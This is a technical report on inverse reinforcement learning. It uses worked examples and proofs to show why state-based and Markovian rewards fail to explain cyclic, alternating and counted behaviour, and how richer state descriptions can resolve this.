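# Inferring rewards from cyclic and repeated tasks in inverse reinforcement learning

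## Inverse reinforcement learning and three kinds of repeated task

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent pursues from its observed behaviour and a model of its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a numerical score for each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. Stuart Russell defined the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000.

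People infer a reward either because it is interesting in itself, as in a model of how an animal forages or how a rival plays poker, or because they want to train a machine to do what an expert does. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project of the latter kind, in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter. Copying the operator's actions would be simpler, but a copied rule for choosing actions can become useless after a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the controls. The reward usually still applies after such a change, and a machine can work out new behaviour from it.

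Another application in that survey is predicting the route of guards on a perimeter patrol. The guards' movement is repetitive, like plenty of other purposeful behaviour. A shuttle bus alternates between two terminals, and a swimmer does a set number of lengths and gets out. Such repetition is hard to represent in the most common form of IRL, which infers a fixed reward for each place. Researchers sometimes remove it from the data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or "too cyclic".

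### States, actions, values and rewards

Nearly all of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

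A ring of four states, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, is a good enough example for most purposes. In every state the agent can step clockwise, step anticlockwise, or stay. Moves always succeed.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general sense, given in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), a policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, so it is the same on every visit to that state. On the ring, "always step clockwise" is stationary, but "step clockwise until you have been round three times" is not, because it depends on the number of laps completed.

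The value of a policy $\pi$ at a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$ for ever, with a reward $t$ steps away shrunk by a factor $\gamma^t$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

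$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^\pi(s')$$

A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action with the highest Q-value, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ denote the values under an optimal policy. Suppose state 2 of the ring has a reward of 1, the other states have a reward of 0, and $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent that stays in state 2 forever collects $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, so $V^*(2) = 2$. States 1 and 3 are one step away and have value 1. State 4 is two steps away and has value 0.5. In state 1, the Q-value of stepping clockwise is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, compared with 0.5 for staying and 0.25 for stepping anticlockwise.

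The reward in this example is *state-based*, meaning that it has the form $R(s)$ and depends only on the agent's current state. An *action-based* reward $R(s,a)$ can also depend on the agent's action, so it could be positive for each clockwise step and zero for staying. A third form, $R(s,a,s')$, can also depend on the next state. All three are *Markovian* because none depends on anything before the current step. A *history-dependent* reward can depend on earlier steps. For example, it might reward the third lap of the ring but not the fourth, although the agent passes through the same states and takes the same actions on both.

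IRL researchers have often deliberately chosen the narrowest of these forms. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) makes the reward depend only on the state to avoid overfitting, because a typical problem offers little information about the value of actions. This statistical caution is sensible, since a reward with more free parameters can fit accidents of the demonstration, but it gives no reason to think that real agents care only about which state they are in.

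### Why the inverse problem has many solutions

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner receives an MDP without its reward and a demonstration of an agent's behavior. The demonstration is a list of state-action pairs $O = \{(s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_k,a_k)\}$, and the learner must find the reward that best explains it.

Many rewards explain any given list perfectly, so "best" has to mean more than fitting the list. The simplest such reward gives every state the same number $c$. An agent with this reward collects $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever it does, so every action in every state has the same Q-value and every behaviour is optimal. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), begin their account of the problem with this solution.

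Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards that make a known policy optimal. For state-based rewards, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write the condition as a set of linear inequalities, one group for each action $a$:

$$(P_a - P_\pi)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \le 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, $P_a$ is the matrix for an agent that takes $a$ everywhere, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the list of values $V^\pi$. The condition means that switching to $a$ for one step never raises the expected value of the next state. A constant reward always satisfies it because it makes all the values equal. The rows of both matrices sum to one, so multiplying equal values by the difference between the matrices gives zero.

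Getting rid of constants would not leave a unique answer either. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the optimal policy, and quite different rewards can make the same actions optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the agent keeps returning to one state, $s_1$, from which it stays put with probability 0.4 and moves to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value $s_1$ itself, or it may value $s_2$ or $s_3$ and return to $s_1$ because that is the way to reach them. Watching more of the same behaviour will not show which explanation is right.

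So a method needs a further principle for choosing among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell prefer the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir instead keep all the candidates and assign a probability to each.

### The softmax choice model and Bayes' rule

To get probabilities over rewards, Ramachandran and Amir first need the probability of the behaviour given a reward. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward rather than exploring, and that it follows a stationary policy, one that "does not change depending on the actions and observations made in previous time steps". The second assumption lets them treat each state-action pair as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities.

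For a single pair they use what is now usually called a softmax choice model, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its optimal Q-value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the agent's competence. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it picks the best action almost every time. Mistakes are possible but costly ones are rare, so the learner need not assume an infallible expert. (Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator into one overall constant. It depends on $R$, though, so the version above keeps it, as Michini and How do.) Bayes' rule then gives

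$$P(R \mid O) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

where $P(R)$ is the prior, the probability of each reward before any evidence.

Here is one update on the ring, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$. Suppose only three rewards are possible, each with prior probability 1/3: a reward of 1 at state 2, a reward of 1 at state 4, or a constant reward. The agent starts in state 1 and steps clockwise to state 2. Under the first reward, the Q-values worked out above are 1 for clockwise, 0.5 for staying and 0.25 for anticlockwise, so the observed step has probability $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.63$. Under the second reward, clockwise is the worst choice. Under the constant reward, all three actions are equally likely.

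| Reward | Probability of the clockwise step | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at state 2 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 1 at state 4 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The constant reward is still possible, but it makes every step optimal, so it predicts no particular step and loses probability to a reward that predicts what the agent did. If the agent then steps clockwise again, from state 2 to state 3, the probability of the first reward falls from 0.57 to 0.45, because an agent that valued state 2 would most likely have stayed there. The probability of the constant reward rises back to 0.37.

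In real problems the learner considers a continuum of rewards, and the prior matters more. A uniform prior represents ignorance. Gaussian and Laplacian priors favour rewards close to zero in most states, and a Beta prior suits planning problems where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own, because it returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. They also prove that a learner who wants to act well, rather than estimate the reward, should average the rewards over the posterior and follow the optimal policy for that average.

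Testing a candidate reward takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the reward's optimal Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring rewards and updates the previous optimal policy when it is no longer optimal, which takes less computation than solving each MDP from scratch. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampler that has much simpler computation at each step and scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states.

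Two other families of methods come up often. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) introduced maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour better than every alternative by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Maximum-entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, assigns probabilities to whole paths. When the outcome of every move is certain, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The method fits the reward so that the expected features of a path match those in the demonstrations. Its probabilities can differ from those of the softmax choice model. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. The softmax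 choice model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

### Loops, alternation and counting

Michini and How call a task cyclic when the agent begins and ends in the same state, such as when a robot leaves its starting point, does some jobs and comes back. The definition is fine for their purposes, but it covers behaviours that need different kinds of reward. The division into three kinds below is this report's own and is used only to keep the cases clear.

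A **simple loop** is a circuit in which the agent always leaves each state by the same action. The simplest example is going clockwise round the ring for ever. A long demonstration repeats the pairs (1, clockwise), (2, clockwise), (3, clockwise) and (4, clockwise), with no conflicting pairs. A stationary policy reproduces it exactly, so the behaviour satisfies Ramachandran and Amir's second assumption. This does not show whether any state-based reward would lead an agent to behave this way.

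In an **alternating task** the right action at a revisited state depends on what the agent did before. Picture a figure of eight with a crossing state $X$, two states $l_1$ and $l_2$ on the left loop, and two states $r_1$ and $r_2$ on the right. At $X$ the agent can go left or right. Inside a loop its only action is to move on to the next state, and each loop leads back to $X$. The agent takes the loops in turn:

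$$X \to l_1 \to l_2 \to X \to r_1 \to r_2 \to X \to l_1 \to \dots$$

The demonstration now contains both ($X$, left) and ($X$, right). No deterministic stationary policy produces both, and a random one must choose left with the same probability at every visit to $X$. The softmax choice model multiplies the probabilities of separate pairs, so it gives the sequence left, right, left, right the same probability as left, left, right, right. The order of the choices, which an ordinary observer would notice first, therefore does not affect the inference.

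A **counted task** is one that the agent repeats a set number of times and then stops. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 of the ring, goes round clockwise three times, and then stays in state 1. It takes the clockwise action on its first three visits to state 1 and chooses to stay on the fourth, so the demonstration again contains conflicting pairs. On the figure of eight, the agent only has to remember which loop came last, and the pattern can go on for ever, whereas on the ring it has to remember how many laps it has finished. A task of ten laps therefore requires a longer count than a task of three.

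These labels depend on what counts as a state. If each state in the figure of eight included the last loop taken, $X$ would split into two states, $X$-after-left and $X$-after-right. The agent would always go right from $X$-after-left and left from $X$-after-right, so the alternating task would become a simple loop through six states.

"Repeated" in IRL can also mean that the same person performs a series of different tasks and the learner looks for preferences common to all of them. With the taxi data, for example, Ziebart and colleagues treated each trip as its own MDP with its own destination, and learned one set of preferences about road types, speeds and turns from all the trips in the training set. Each new trip can show the same preferences on different roads. A driver who circles one block three times while waiting for a passenger is instead repeating something within a single task.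 Loops, alternation and counting come from this second kind of repetition.

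## Why one reward on states cannot explain a loop

An agent that goes round the ring forever follows a stationary policy, as Ramachandran and Amir assume a demonstrator does, but no reward on states makes going round better than every alternative. If some states have a higher reward than others, the agent does better by staying in a high-reward state than by going round. If all states have the same reward, going round is only as good as any other behaviour.

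Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, describe the difficulty more mildly. They write that a single reward for cyclic behaviour needs a large number of redundant rewards on state-action pairs, and their complaint is that this is inefficient. That is fair for a simple loop, which an action-based reward can explain. With a reward on states alone the loop is impossible to explain, however many numbers the reward contains, and in the alternating task rewards on state-action pairs fail too. (The proofs and numbers for the ring and the figure of eight are this report's own, except where a step has a named source.)

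### Going round forces all the values to be equal

Suppose that "always step clockwise" is optimal on the four-state ring for some reward $R(s)$, and let $V(s)$ be its values. In state $s$, stepping clockwise has Q-value $R(s) + \gamma V(s+1)$ and staying has Q-value $R(s) + \gamma V(s)$, where state 5 means state 1 again. The term $R(s)$ is the same in both. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes this cancellation when deriving the optimality condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: with a state-based reward, the agent has already collected $R(s)$ by being in $s$, so only the value of the next state can favour one action over another. Clockwise is therefore at least as good as staying only if $V(s+1) \ge V(s)$. This has to hold at every state, which gives

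$$V(1) \le V(2) \le V(3) \le V(4) \le V(1)$$

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four values equal some $v$. Under the clockwise policy, $V(s) = R(s) + \gamma V(s+1)$, so $R(s) = (1-\gamma)v$ in every state. Circling is therefore optimal only if the reward is constant, in which case every policy is optimal.

The argument holds for any number of states and changes little when moves are noisy. If a clockwise step sometimes fails, the condition becomes that the expected value after the step is at least $V(s)$. The states that can follow the highest-valued state must then have an average value at least as high as its own. None of them can be higher, so they all share the highest value. The same reasoning applies to their successors, so every state on the ring has the same value.

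The agent does need the option of staying put. Suppose it can only step clockwise or anticlockwise. The condition is then $V(s+1) \ge V(s-1)$, which on four states ties state 1 to state 3 and state 2 to state 4, but does not tie the two pairs to each other. The reward $(1,0,1,0)$ now makes circling optimal. It also makes circling the other way optimal, and shuttling between states 1 and 2, because every possible move leads from a rewarded state to an unrewarded one or back. So there is still no reward that picks out the clockwise direction. (On a ring with an odd number of states, jumps of two reach every state and only constant rewards are left.)

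The loop may be part of a larger environment, such as a circuit of squares on a big grid. The rewards around the circuit must still be equal, by the same argument, but squares off the circuit can have lower rewards. A reward of 1 on the circuit and 0 elsewhere is a valid answer, and a learner that found it would know something about where the agent likes to be. But under this reward, staying on any square of the circuit is exactly as good as travelling around it.

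### How much better parking is

Suppose state 1 has a reward of 1, every other state has a reward of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that stays in state 1 collects 1 at every step, for a discounted return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. An agent that starts in state 1 and goes around the loop collects 1 at every fourth step, for a discounted return of $1/(1-0.9^4) \approx 2.9$.

Adding rewards to the other states narrows the gap between circling and staying in state 1. Circling is worth about 5.3 with the reward $(1,0,1,0)$, about 7.9 with $(1,1,1,0)$, and 10 with $(1,1,1,1)$. Staying in state 1 is worth 10 in every case, so circling is worth as much only when all four states have the same reward.

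Discounting penalises an agent for waiting three steps between rewards, but a single reward on states cannot explain the loop even without discounting. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward per step, so waiting carries no penalty. Circling earns the mean of the rewards on the loop, and staying in the best state earns the largest of them. The largest is at least the mean, and the two are equal only if all the rewards are equal.

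### What Bayesian IRL concludes from more laps

The argument so far assumes a demonstrator who never errs. The softmax choice model in Bayesian IRL allows mistakes, but it still can't explain circling very well as a somewhat clumsy pursuit of a reward in one place, and we can calculate exactly how poor the explanation is.

Take a ring of $N$ states, at least three, on which moves always succeed. The term $R(s)$ cancels from the softmax just as it did above, which leaves only the values of the three states the agent could be in next. Writing $x_s = \alpha\gamma V^*(s)$, the probability of stepping clockwise from $s$ is

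$$p_s = \frac{e^{x_{s+1}}}{e^{x_{s-1}} + e^{x_s} + e^{x_{s+1}}}$$

The exponential function is convex, so the average of three exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. (Equivalently, the logarithm of the denominator, known as log-sum-exp, is at least $\log 3$ plus the mean of the three exponents.) Hence

$$\log p_s \le x_{s+1} - \frac{x_{s-1} + x_s + x_{s+1}}{3} - \log 3$$

Now add this up over a complete lap. Each $x$ appears once with weight $+1$ and three times with weight $-\tfrac13$, so they all cancel:

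$$\log P(\text{lap}) \le -N\log 3, \qquad P(\text{lap}) \le 3^{-N}$$

The cap $3^{-N}$ is the probability that an agent picking at random among advancing, staying and reversing completes a clockwise lap, so no state-based reward predicts circling better than chance. A reward reaches the cap only if the three neighbouring values are equal at every state. All the values on the ring are then equal, which makes the reward flat.

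In the worked example of Bayes' rule on the ring, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, the agent took two clockwise steps from state 1, and the learner considered three rewards, each with prior probability 1/3. If the agent keeps moving clockwise, the posterior probabilities change as follows.

| Clockwise steps seen | Reward of 1 at state 2 | Reward of 1 at state 4 | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
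| 1 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 4 (one lap) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 12 (three laps) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 20 (five laps) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 40 (ten laps) | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

A complete lap has probability $1/81 \approx 0.012$ under the constant reward and about 0.007 under either of the others. Each additional lap multiplies the odds of each lopsided reward, relative to the constant one, by about 0.58. The multiplier differs for other lopsided rewards but is always below 1. So the more laps the demonstrator completes, the higher the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator having no preference.

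Adjusting $\alpha$, the confidence in the agent's competence, doesn't rescue the inference. Setting $\alpha = 0$ does reach the cap whatever the reward, because an agent with $\alpha = 0$ picks its actions at random. A learner that is unsure about both the reward and the competence will thus conclude that a demonstrator who has done a thousand flawless laps is either indifferent or incompetent. (If one treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant, as Ramachandran and Amir do, a flat reward wins for a reason that has nothing to do with loops. Raising a state's reward never lowers a Q-value, so under a uniform prior the most probable reward gives every state the maximum, whatever the demonstration.)

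Counting free parameters makes the cap less surprising. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that a randomised stationary policy with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $n(k-1)$ free parameters, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. A policy on the four-state ring has eight, but a state-based reward has only four, so most policies, including noisy ones, can't come from any state-based reward. Cao and colleagues study agents that receive a bonus for randomness, which leads to a softmax over slightly different values. The cap also applies to those agents, because its proof uses only the fact that the next state's value determines the choice.

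An incomplete lap is another matter. If the demonstration stops after $m$ steps from state 1, with $m < N$, the terms no longer cancel, and the upper bound becomes

$$\log P \le -m\log 3 + \tfrac13\left[\,2(x_{m+1} - x_1) + (x_m - x_N)\right]$$

The bracket is positive if the states near the end of the path have higher values than those near the start. A reward near the end can then predict the path better than chance, sometimes far better. On a ring of twelve states, five clockwise steps have probability $1/243$ under a flat reward. With a reward at the sixth state instead, their probability approaches 1 as the reward grows.

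That inference is sensible because the agent did walk straight to the sixth state, but the other seven steps undermine it. The length of the recording can therefore determine the apparent goal. Someone who cuts a recording of a circling agent into short clips will find goal-seeking in each clip, with a goal near where the clip ends. A few extra steps after many complete laps have the same effect, but the advantage they give to an uneven reward shrinks as the number of laps grows.

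### Visit frequencies do not show the direction

Other IRL methods summarise the demonstration by how much time the agent spends in different kinds of state, rather than scoring individual actions, and look for a policy that matches this summary. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced a well-known method of this type with a theoretical guarantee. It was one of the three single-reward methods that failed to converge on Michini and How's loop demonstrations.

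Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as whether a car is in the middle lane, and assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. A policy's *feature expectations* are its expected discounted totals of the features:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

The value of the policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The learner can imitate the expert without knowing $w$, because a policy whose feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's also has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

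The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the largest margin. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, it stops. Otherwise, it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list.

Suppose each state on the ring has its own feature, so that $\mu$ counts discounted visits, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of the four states. An agent that always steps clockwise is then equally likely to be in any state at every later step. The same is true of an agent that always steps anticlockwise, never moves, or chooses among the three actions at random. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all four agents have feature expectations of 2.5 per state. Any other state features would also give them identical expectations, because the agents have the same chance of being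 in each state at each step.

If the algorithm's list begins with "stay where you are", the margin is zero at the first check, and the algorithm returns an imitator that never moves. The guarantee still holds, because the two agents earn the same on average under every state-based reward. For example, with a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, circling from a random start is worth 2.5 on average. Staying put is also worth 2.5, because the imitator has a one-in-four chance of starting in state 1, where staying is worth 10.

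The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. If the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for each clockwise step, it receives a total of 10 and its motionless imitator receives 0. Abbeel and Ng allow for an expert whose reward differs somewhat from a weighted sum of the features, and show that the imitator's loss is then proportional to the largest error. But their error term is also a function of the state, so it cannot represent a preference for clockwise steps. They acknowledge that the algorithm may not recover the expert's reward, which is harmless as long as the imitator performs as well as the expert, but on the ring the imitator performs worse. Their theorem on sample size gives a number of demonstrations that is enough to estimate $\mu$ accurately, but more demonstrations would not help here because even a perfect estimate contains no information about direction.

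Would a fixed starting point help? A little. If the demonstrator always starts in state 1, a clockwise agent reaches state 2 before state 4, so discounting gives state 2 more weight, and clockwise and anticlockwise agents no longer look alike. But the visits still don't reveal that the agent is circling. Consider an agent that behaves as follows, again with $\gamma = 0.9$:

- in state 1 it stays with probability 0.729 and otherwise steps to state 2
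- in state 2 it stays with probability 0.81 and otherwise steps to state 3
- in state 3 it stays with probability 0.9 and otherwise steps to state 4
- in state 4 it stays for ever.

This agent never completes a lap, but its discounted visits to the four states are 2.91, 2.62, 2.36 and 2.12, exactly the same as those of an agent that starts in state 1 and circles forever.

Maximum-entropy IRL also matches expected features, so it has the same problem if its features describe only states. When the start state is random, a flat reward produces the same expected state visits as a circling agent. Under a flat reward, all paths of the same length are equally probable, so the method predicts a random walk.

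### Alternation defeats action-based rewards too

The ring argument no longer applies if the reward can depend on the action, because a reward for the clockwise step itself doesn't cancel. Such a reward still doesn't explain the alternating task on the figure of eight.

Let $G_l$ be the discounted reward the agent collects on one left loop, counted from the moment it leaves the crossing $X$, and $G_r$ the same for the right loop. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Each loop takes three steps, so the next loop's reward shrinks by a factor $g = \gamma^3$. An agent that always goes left gets $G_l/(1-g)$ and one that always goes right gets $G_r/(1-g)$. An agent that alternates, starting with the left loop, gets

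$$\frac{G_l + gG_r}{1-g^2} = \frac{1}{1+g}\cdot\frac{G_l}{1-g} + \frac{g}{1+g}\cdot\frac{G_r}{1-g}$$

This is a weighted average of the other two values, with positive weights that add up to one. It can't exceed the larger value, and it equals the larger value only if the two are the same. So if alternating is optimal, then $G_l = G_r$, and always going left, always going right, and tossing a coin at the crossing are also optimal.

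This follows from a standard fact about MDPs, which Cao and colleagues also use: for any Markovian reward, there is an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Memory therefore never increases the reward an agent can get, so seeking more reward cannot explain why the agent remembers which loop came last. A reward on states cannot explain the counted task for the same reason. The agent sometimes steps clockwise from state 1 and sometimes stays there, so if its behaviour is optimal, both actions are optimal, and always staying or always stepping clockwise would have been just as good.

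If left and right have equal Q-values, the agent will sometimes alternate between them, but seldom for long. The softmax choice model turns equal Q-values into a 50/50 choice, so the agent produces a given sequence of ten alternating choices with probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$. No Markovian reward can do better, because the softmax choice model always gives a stationary policy when the reward is Markovian. If a stationary policy goes left with probability $p$ at every visit, five lefts and five rights in a given order have probability $p^5(1-p)^5$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$.

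A longer demonstration makes the problem worse, as more laps do on the ring. Cao and colleagues note that a learner can estimate a randomised policy from a long enough recording by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. For an alternating agent, the estimated probability of going left at $X$ converges to one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin at $X$ gives the same estimate, so the learner then treats the two agents identically.

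### Which tasks have a reward at all

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether there is always a reward that will lead a reward-maximising agent to perform the task a designer has in mind. This matters for IRL because a learner can't infer a reward that doesn't exist.

They consider three ways to state a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** In the basic version, a reward succeeds if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all others are worse. In a looser version the acceptable policies may differ in value, provided that each of them beats every unacceptable one.
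- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some policies above others, and the values have to follow the ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and their discounted rewards have to follow the ranking.

For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markovian reward, even if the reward can depend on the action and the next state. Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The acceptable policies are "always north", "always south", "always east" and "always west", and no reward makes these four better than every other policy. One of their proofs shows why. If such a reward exists, one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the acceptable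 set. But "always north" and "always east" differ on every square, and the policies in between are all unacceptable.

The other main example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. They compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states, because the best action in one state can't depend on what the agent does in the other. They say that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help.

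The alternating task closely resembles the XOR example, with two visits to $X$ in place of two states. It can't be expressed as a set of acceptable policies in their sense, because their policies are all deterministic and stationary, and no such policy alternates. It does fit their third format, as an ordering over trajectories of two loops from $X$ that ranks left-then-right above both left-then-left and right-then-right. The first comparison requires $G_l + gG_r > G_l + gG_l$, so $G_r > G_l$. The second requires $G_l + gG_r > G_r + gG_r$, so $G_l > G_r$, which contradicts the first.

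The ring is not one of the tasks that Abel and colleagues prove inexpressible, because "always clockwise" is a single stationary policy and an action-based reward can express it. It becomes inexpressible when the reward must depend only on the state, $R(s)$. One of their environments shows how restrictive this is. From a start state, the agent moves at random to one of two other states, whatever action it takes. In each of those two, it can stay or switch to the other, so there are four deterministic policies. A state-based reward can single out "stay in the first, leave the second" by rewarding the first state, and the reverse by rewarding the second. It can't single out "always switch", which is a ring of two states, or even "always stay", because either would require each state to have a higher value than the other.

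Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies it goes roughly like this:

1. Compute each acceptable policy's expected discounted visits, as in Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. A policy's value is its visits multiplied by the unknown rewards and summed, so it is linear in the rewards.
2. List the *fringe*, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
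3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal values, and to beat every policy on the fringe by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Find the largest possible $\varepsilon$ by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. If it is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise there are none.

Checking the fringe is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any bad policy into an optimal one. The series passes through the fringe before it reaches the acceptable set, so some fringe policy is at least as good as the bad one. The whole test runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any of infinitely many values.

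One can do the test by hand for "always clockwise" with a state-based reward and a random start. The fringe includes four policies that each stay put in one particular state and step clockwise in the others. Each policy visits the state where it stays put many times and the others few times. The average over the four policies is 2.5 visits per state, the same as for the clockwise policy. For any reward $R(s)$, the value of always going clockwise is therefore exactly the average of the four policies' values. It can't exceed all four, so the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is zero.

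Such failures also occur outside examples built to produce them. Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be expressed by any reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more unlike each other. They warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also not much like the tasks people demonstrate, so the results are weak evidence of how often IRL runs into the problem in practice.

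Some counterexamples to the idea that rewards can represent any goal don't matter for IRL. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The paper explains that no reward can rank one policy above the other. But no demonstration could show the difference either, whereas anyone watching the agent can see it alternate.

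A reward made of several numbers instead of one avoids some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it. This covers the agent that should always move in one direction. Its results don't cover preferences among trajectories, which it leaves to future work, so they don't settle the figure of eight. The limits that Abel and colleagues prove also apply only to a reward that is Markovian in the same states as the environment. Once the state at the crossing includes the last loop taken, an ordinary action-based reward can single out the alternating agent.

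## Keeping one reward but letting it depend on more than location

An ordinary reward works for the figure of eight once the crossing is split into two states. This suggests that, more generally, a demonstration that looks periodic may be evidence that the learner has described the state badly rather than that the agent has several rewards. A person who works, eats lunch and goes back to work keeps the same preferences throughout. They stop for lunch because they have become hungry, and they already preferred eating to working when hungry.

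### When a goal has a single reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that one can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out exactly when this is true. Two of its four authors, David Abel and Will Dabney, also worked on the earlier paper about tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

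The paper treats a goal as a preference over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Its first four conditions are the usual ones for rational choice under uncertainty, from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- The agent can compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them.
- Preferences don't run in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
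- If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference that meets these conditions has a utility $u(h)$ for each history $h$. The reward for a new step can be the increase in utility from that step. So a single reward always exists for such a preference, but it may depend on the agent's entire history.

A Markovian reward needs a fifth condition, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. Written in utilities, with $t\cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by a future $A$, it is

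$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse which one is preferred. The paper proves that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if it can be represented by a Markovian reward with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

An agent that wants to alternate is rational by the standard of the first four conditions and breaks only the fifth. It prefers a right loop after a left one and a left loop after a right one, so changing the first loop reverses its ranking of what comes next. The same pattern appears in another of the paper's examples, where an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received. No Markovian reward can explain this choice unless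 the state records the first number.

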